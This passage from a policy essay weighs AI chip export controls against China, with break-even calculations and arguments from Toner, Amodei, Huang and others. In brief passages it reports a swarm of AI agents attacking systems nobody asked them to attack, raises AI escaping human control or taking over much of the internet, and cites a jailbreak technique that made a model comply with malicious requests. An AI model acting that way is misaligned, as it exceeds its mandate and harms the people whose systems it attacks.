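The open flaws have done little visible harm so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic, and concludes that the company exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but the number could also be low because most of the published flaws were patched in time, or because attackers did not yet have a model good enough to exploit them.

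### Harms that are hard to defend against

The strongest reply to Toner, and to Narayanan and Kapoor, is that software is unusually easy to defend. A company can patch millions of computers overnight, but to protect people against a new virus, researchers have to develop, test and mass-produce a vaccine while the virus spreads. If the defences against a capability will take ten years and the capability becomes common after eight months, people will be exposed for more than nine years, and no realistic adaptation buffer would be long enough to prevent that. Proponents of this view conclude that such capabilities still need to be restricted, even if restriction has serious drawbacks and some people get around it.

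In this case every month of delay is useful, since the defences are never ready early. But matching a fixed capability still gets cheaper over time, and a restriction that holds for two years leaves most of the exposure in place. The argument is a reason to value prevention, not evidence that prevention is possible.

Physical materials may be easier to control than the model. Someone who follows a model's instructions for making a virus still needs equipment and usually DNA made to order, and the companies that sell the DNA can check their customers and orders. This screening resembles the controls on uranium more than any control on AI models does. Toner lists it among the defences to build during the buffer, along with stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that work against many strains. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known viruses.

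Toner also exempts AI systems that escape human control from her argument. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against them, because people have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals misuse but none of adapting to machines more capable than they are. Policies against this danger target frontier development itself, which still requires enormous computing clusters that governments could restrict. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that favours halting the development of superintelligent AI, wants an international agreement to cover research as well as chips. He guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, a figure he calls speculative.

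## What a delay is worth, and what each view recommends

Delaying hackers stops being useful once the software they want to attack has been repaired. A rival state, however, will draw military and economic strength from a technology for as long as it has the technology, so a government that delays such a rival needs to know how it plans to use the extra time.

### What time can buy

A delay could bring the largest gain if some future capability will give a lasting advantage to whoever can use it most, and the control leaves the rival short of it at that moment. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes this case for AI. The company wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. The paper points out that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government would have had first use of its hacking ability. It also argues that a state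 can field a new AI capability in weeks, so a lead of months would matter in war. That may be true of hacking tools, but armies usually need much longer to change their training and organisation, as Horowitz found with older weapons.

A leader could also use part of its lead to work on safety. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that a country two years ahead could perhaps devote six months to making its models safe. If two developers are level, whichever stops to test its model falls behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety and speed conflict much less than this, because safety rules might slow American companies' progress by 1–2% and their advantage in compute is roughly tenfold. Both could be right, since requiring tests delays a developer much less than devoting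 six months to safety.

A government can also offer to lift restrictions in exchange for an agreement. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept an agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. If the United States uses export controls for this, it has to be willing to lift them once China agrees, so permanent controls have no value in a negotiation.

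A delay can also preserve a lead in weapons, as NATO hoped the Cold War embargo would, but only while the leader keeps improving its own weapons.

Sometimes the rival government changes before it gets the technology, or soon after. The Soviet Union collapsed while CoCom was still operating, and Saddam Hussein lost his nuclear programme because he invaded Kuwait. Nobody could have planned on either event, but a long delay leaves more time for luck. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the rival's government falls or changes course:

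over seven years: 1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13%

over six months: 1 − 0.98^0.5 ≈ 1%

Seven years is a plausible delay for China's use of EUV machines, while six months is near the top of the plausible range for its AI models. The hope of political change during the delay is therefore a weak argument for controlling the machines and hardly any argument for controlling the chips.

### What it costs

The most obvious cost is lost sales. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that American chip companies that lose market share in China also lose the revenue they need to develop their next products. FPIF's *The Chip War with China Is Failing* cites economic modelling in which sustained losses like these cut research spending and weaken American firms.

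The damage is smaller if companies can find other buyers. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law and Economics, quotes an analysis by SemiAnalysis of American chipmaking equipment firms. SemiAnalysis found that the first 24 months of controls were among the best in the firms' history, because customers elsewhere made up for lost Chinese orders within a few quarters. But Chinese fabs were also stockpiling the tools they could still buy, so those two years probably understate what the controls cost the firms.

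Controls also use up influence. Washington can cut off a customer that depends on American chips, but only once, and a customer that expects it will look for other suppliers. A May 2026 CSIS assessment, cited by FPIF, found that China responded to every tightening by putting more state money into its own industry. The result could be a stronger rival later, although Chinese toolmakers would have grown somewhat without the controls.

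Other governments react too. Allies resent losing sales because of a policy they didn't choose, as the Dutch do now and the builders of the Soviet gas pipeline did in 1982. The target may also have chokepoints of its own. China refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for electric motors and missiles, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States.

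ICLE also raises a risk involving Taiwan. A Chinese attack on the island would probably wreck TSMC's factories, which helps deter China as long as Chinese companies need TSMC's chips. If they can't buy the chips anyway, or have learned to make their own, China has less to lose from a war. It would still have its foreign trade to lose, so the effect on the chance of war is probably small, but a war would do enormous damage.

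### A break-even calculation

The gains and costs come at different times, so the value of a control depends on which arrives first. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that a control on AI chips is worth 10 to the United States if a decisive AI capability comes soon, while China is still short of chips. If the capability comes late, after China has built its own chip industry, the control has cost sales and influence and has helped to create a stronger rival, for a loss of 4. If p is the chance that the capability comes soon, then

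expected value = 10 × p − 4 × (1 − p) = 14p − 4

and the control is worth having if

p > 4/14 ≈ 29%

Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects a gain of 3 from the control, while someone who puts it at 10% expects a loss of 2.6. They could disagree about whether to impose the control even if they agreed about everything it does to China.

ICLE argues that the real debate has this form. Its 2025 brief cites Amodei's forecast that "super powerful AI" could emerge by 2026 or 2027. The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubted that controls would work over a longer period, because they would encourage competition in an industry that America dominates. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thought the restrictions would make China win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert added a few years to AI company heads' forecasts, because they have reasons to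 predict fast progress, and arrived at 2030 or a little later.

"Soon" means before China can supply itself, so estimating p also requires a forecast of when that will happen. Suppose the decisive capability is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036. If China can supply itself from the start of 2032, five of those years count as soon and p is 50%. If it can do so from the start of 2029, only two years count, p is 20%, and the control is no longer worth having. Two people who agree about AI could therefore disagree about chip controls because they disagree about Chinese lithography.

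The answer also depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss.

| Assumption | Gain if soon | Loss if late | Break-even chance of "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| A short lead is worth little | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| The control creates a much stronger rival | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Most of the loss has already happened | 10 | 1 | 9% |

The last row may be close to the present situation. If China's move to domestic chips is now irreversible, as the Global Times' observers believe, lifting the controls would undo little of the harm they have caused. Keeping them could then make sense even if imposing them was a mistake.

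### Where the calculation is too simple

The sum treats the control as a one-time decision, but a government can change its mind. If it checks every year whether "soon" still looks likely, it can drop the control before the full loss builds up. This makes the control more attractive than the sum suggests, provided the government would drop it.

Rare disasters work against the control. Suppose it raises the chance of a war over Taiwan by two percentage points, and the war would cost 100 on the same scale. This subtracts 2 from the expected value whenever the capability comes:

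14p − 4 − 2 > 0, so p > 6/14 ≈ 43%

A change of two percentage points in the chance of a war raises the break-even chance by half, yet no intelligence agency could measure a change that small.

There may also be no decisive moment. At the Senate hearing on Nvidia, Tim Scott said that "there will be a winner" in the race to control machine intelligence, according to the transcript from Hendrix. Anthropic favours tighter controls too, but it warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. If Anthropic is right, the controls would bring many modest gains over the years instead of one large one, and would need to keep working for much longer.

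The points also measure only American interests. A Chinese official would reverse most of the signs, and a European one might doubt that a decisive American advantage is worth 10 points. All three would lose from a war or an AI system that escapes human control.

### Amodei's case for holding China back

Amodei thinks the decisive capability may be close. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. He attributes this mainly to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

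Recursive self-improvement could make a short lead much more valuable. Suppose a leader and a follower both start with AI at an ability of 1. The leader's AI takes 12 months to double in ability, and the next doublings take 6, 3 and 1.5 months because each generation speeds up work on the next. The follower goes through the same steps six months later.

| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage |
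|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 times |

The gap in ability keeps growing even though the lag stays the same. If each doubling took 12 months, the advantage would stay at 1.4 times. People who agree that controls delay Chinese models by only a few months can therefore disagree about whether those months matter.

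The acceleration might not last, because AI research also needs experiments, which take chips and time. Rhodium Group reports that models cannot yet build their successors without human help, though they may be close. For Rhodium, the main open question is whether reaching that point would give the leader a decisive advantage or bring benefits gradually.

Amodei wants to slow down partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. He believes that spending an extra year or two now on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk.

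Chinese models are seven or eight months behind, so American companies that took an extra year by themselves would probably lose their lead. If the tests that Anthropic cites are representative, they would lose it to developers who do less about safety. In those tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common technique for getting around safeguards was used, compared with 8% for American models.

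Rhodium Group takes Anthropic's position to imply that America can safely slow down only if China does too. Amodei himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety while also "holding the line on export controls". He calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

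The two halves of this programme are in tension, because slowing the frontier makes the decisive capability arrive later, which gives China more time to build its own chip industry. If American companies slowed down by two years in the earlier illustration, the capability would arrive between 2029 and 2038. With China supplying itself from 2032, only three of those ten years would count as "soon". The chance of the capability arriving soon would fall from 50% to 30%, barely above the break-even point. The slowdown might still be worth it for safety, but it would make an agreement with China, or firm control over chipmaking machines, more important.

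Some critics think that Amodei is offering far too little. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on improving future ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström, writing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off:

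6 × 14 = 84 days

In 2025 Amodei was willing to spend a quarter of a two-year lead on safety. By that standard, the present eight-month lead allows two months, which is roughly what he has promised. That is still much shorter than the extra year or two that he says would greatly reduce the risk.

Others question whether America needs to hold China back before slowing down. *America First* speculates that Chinese models depend so heavily on public American ones that a joint slowdown by American companies would also slow Chinese companies. It admits having little evidence and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Chinese developers' large-scale collection of Claude's answers suggests that the amount is not negligible.

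### Huang's case for selling

Huang accepts that national security requires some limits on chip sales, so he doesn't hold the strong inevitability view. In a written statement to Congress in December, he argued that banning all sales to China would push the country to build up its own industry. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes his warning that America cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". According to Rhodium Group, he and his allies see recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal course of AI development. On that view, a lead of a few months is worth little, and the long-term harm from controls matters more.

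Anthropic replies that China's drive for self-reliance began years before the controls and has not produced enough chips. It cites a forecast that Huawei's output will equal 4% of Nvidia's total processing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The falling share shows that Huawei isn't catching up yet, but its output could still be growing quickly, because Nvidia's is growing even faster.

Huang also argues that selling to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American technology. But that dependence gives the US government influence only if it is willing to stop the sales, which is itself an export control. Huang's argument is therefore a good reason to use controls sparingly rather than give them up.

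Thompson proposes selling China finished chips while tightening the controls on the machines that make them. Napoleon's blockade did the reverse. It kept out British yarn but not British machines, and French spinning grew. Thompson's policy would leave Chinese chipmakers with strong foreign competition and poor equipment. The policy also fits the evidence that controls on EUV machines have caused a much longer delay than controls on chips. But if the decisive capability came soon, China would have a large stock of American chips to exploit it with, so people who share Amodei's forecast have good reason to reject the idea.

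### What the Chinese say, and who profits

Chinese opinion is divided. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and said imports would not slow China's move to self-sufficiency. If he is right, Huang is wrong on an important point, because sales would strengthen Chinese AI without holding back Chinese chipmakers. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has also complained about the shortage of chips.

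Chinese officials take a different position. President Xi Jinping's keynote at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference referred to "overstretching the national security concept", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*. Chinese officials often use this phrase to criticise American trade restrictions. Anthropic says the people in China who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who are probably trying to influence Washington. That is plausible, but the executives have a motive too, because they want both governments to let them buy better chips.

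Beijing's actions may be better evidence than anyone's statements. It has discouraged its companies from buying American chips even when Washington would allow the sale, giving up computing power now in return for independence later. This makes sense if Chinese leaders expect the decisive capability to come late, or if they expect it soon but think Washington would cut them off just before it arrived.

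Both American companies would profit from the policies they recommend. Huang has described China as a $50 billion AI market that is "effectively closed" to American companies. His lobbying drew more scrutiny after he acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He resigned in November, and the company reinstated him 11 days later at President Trump's behest. During those 11 days, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it had permission to sell them.

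Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it gains if they are short of chips. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is also leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help preserve its lead. But Karpf adds that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which trail Anthropic, responded favourably to Amodei's plan, so it can't be only a scheme to keep Anthropic ahead of its American competitors.

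### What to do if the spread is inevitable

If China will get the technology at about the same time whatever Washington does, refusing to sell it only loses the sale. A government that believed this would sell most things and use the income for research. It might still refuse to supply a secret police force because it thinks taking part in that force's work would be wrong.

It would then try to make better use of the technology than its rival. Astral Codex Ten expects China to do best in applying AI, because it already leads in many kinds of advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure. Anthropic also worries that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. Faster adoption at home is therefore good advice on either view, as is Toner's recommendation to build defences before dangerous capabilities become common.

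The remaining task is to work on governments' motives, as Kemp proposed for nuclear weapons. This will be harder with AI. Many governments decided they could live without a bomb, but hardly any will give up a technology that their companies and hospitals want. Diplomacy could more realistically reduce particular dangerous uses and the fear of falling behind. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline costs very little and can be set up without settling the argument about chips.

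### What to do if delay is possible

A government that wants a delay should control only a few things, but in practice control lists grow. Between 2014 and 2018 the United States added an average of ten Chinese companies a year to its Entity List, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. It added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, many of them for helping Russia get around export controls. Each addition may have had a good reason, but officials have to monitor every company they add. *Hard Then, Harder Now* warns that this growth also encourages other supplier countries to defect.

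The government should enforce the controls it keeps. If a ban leaks badly, the rival can get many of the chips and still have a reason to replace them. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) complain that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Anthropic wants larger enforcement budgets as well as new rules, and smuggling cases such as the Bangkok servers suggest the money would be well spent.

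Allied agreement is essential for chipmaking machines, because the most important supplier is Dutch. It matters less for AI chips, which American companies design, but those chips pass through Taiwan and Southeast Asia on their way to customers.

The government should also say what it wants the time for, because the purpose affects how the controls should be designed. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that controls can work only if they slow China significantly and give the United States time to strengthen its own technology, and that American policy was failing on both counts. If the aim is instead time for safety research, the lead that matters is the one in models, and companies must slow down. If the aim is an agreement, Washington needs to tell Beijing what would get the controls lifted. Elizabeth Warren's statement at the Senate hearing came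 close to Amodei's combination, since she wanted to rein in AI development at home and keep American AI technology from the Chinese military.

A stated purpose makes it possible to review the policy. ICLE recommends regular reassessment against clear measures, which might include China's output of AI chips, its progress towards EUV production and the share of AI research that AI can do by itself. The CoCom lists grew partly because no official wanted the blame for removing an item. If each item lapsed unless the government renewed it, someone would have to defend keeping it. But a rival might wait for the expiry date, so a fixed date for a public review is probably better than automatic expiry.

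### Controls with investment

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report from September, Wessner (2026) takes a position between the two views. He accepts that export controls can delay China's progress but argues that they cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would pair a limited set of controls with sustained investment in American innovation.

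The investment works as insurance against the late case. Suppose it keeps American companies ahead of the industry that China eventually builds, so that the control's loss falls from 4 to 2. If the government would make the investment with or without the control, its cost doesn't affect the choice, and the break-even chance becomes

2 / (10 + 2) ≈ 17%

The control is then worthwhile under more forecasts, which is useful when nobody knows which forecast is right. The investment also partly addresses Babbage's objection that the British ban shrank the market for the people who would invent the next machine.

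Investment does much less if the decisive capability comes soon. A new fab takes years to build and a new research programme usually takes longer to produce results, so money spent in 2027 would hardly affect the balance of computing power in 2028. If Amodei's forecast is right, enforcing the existing controls will matter far more over the next two years than investment will.
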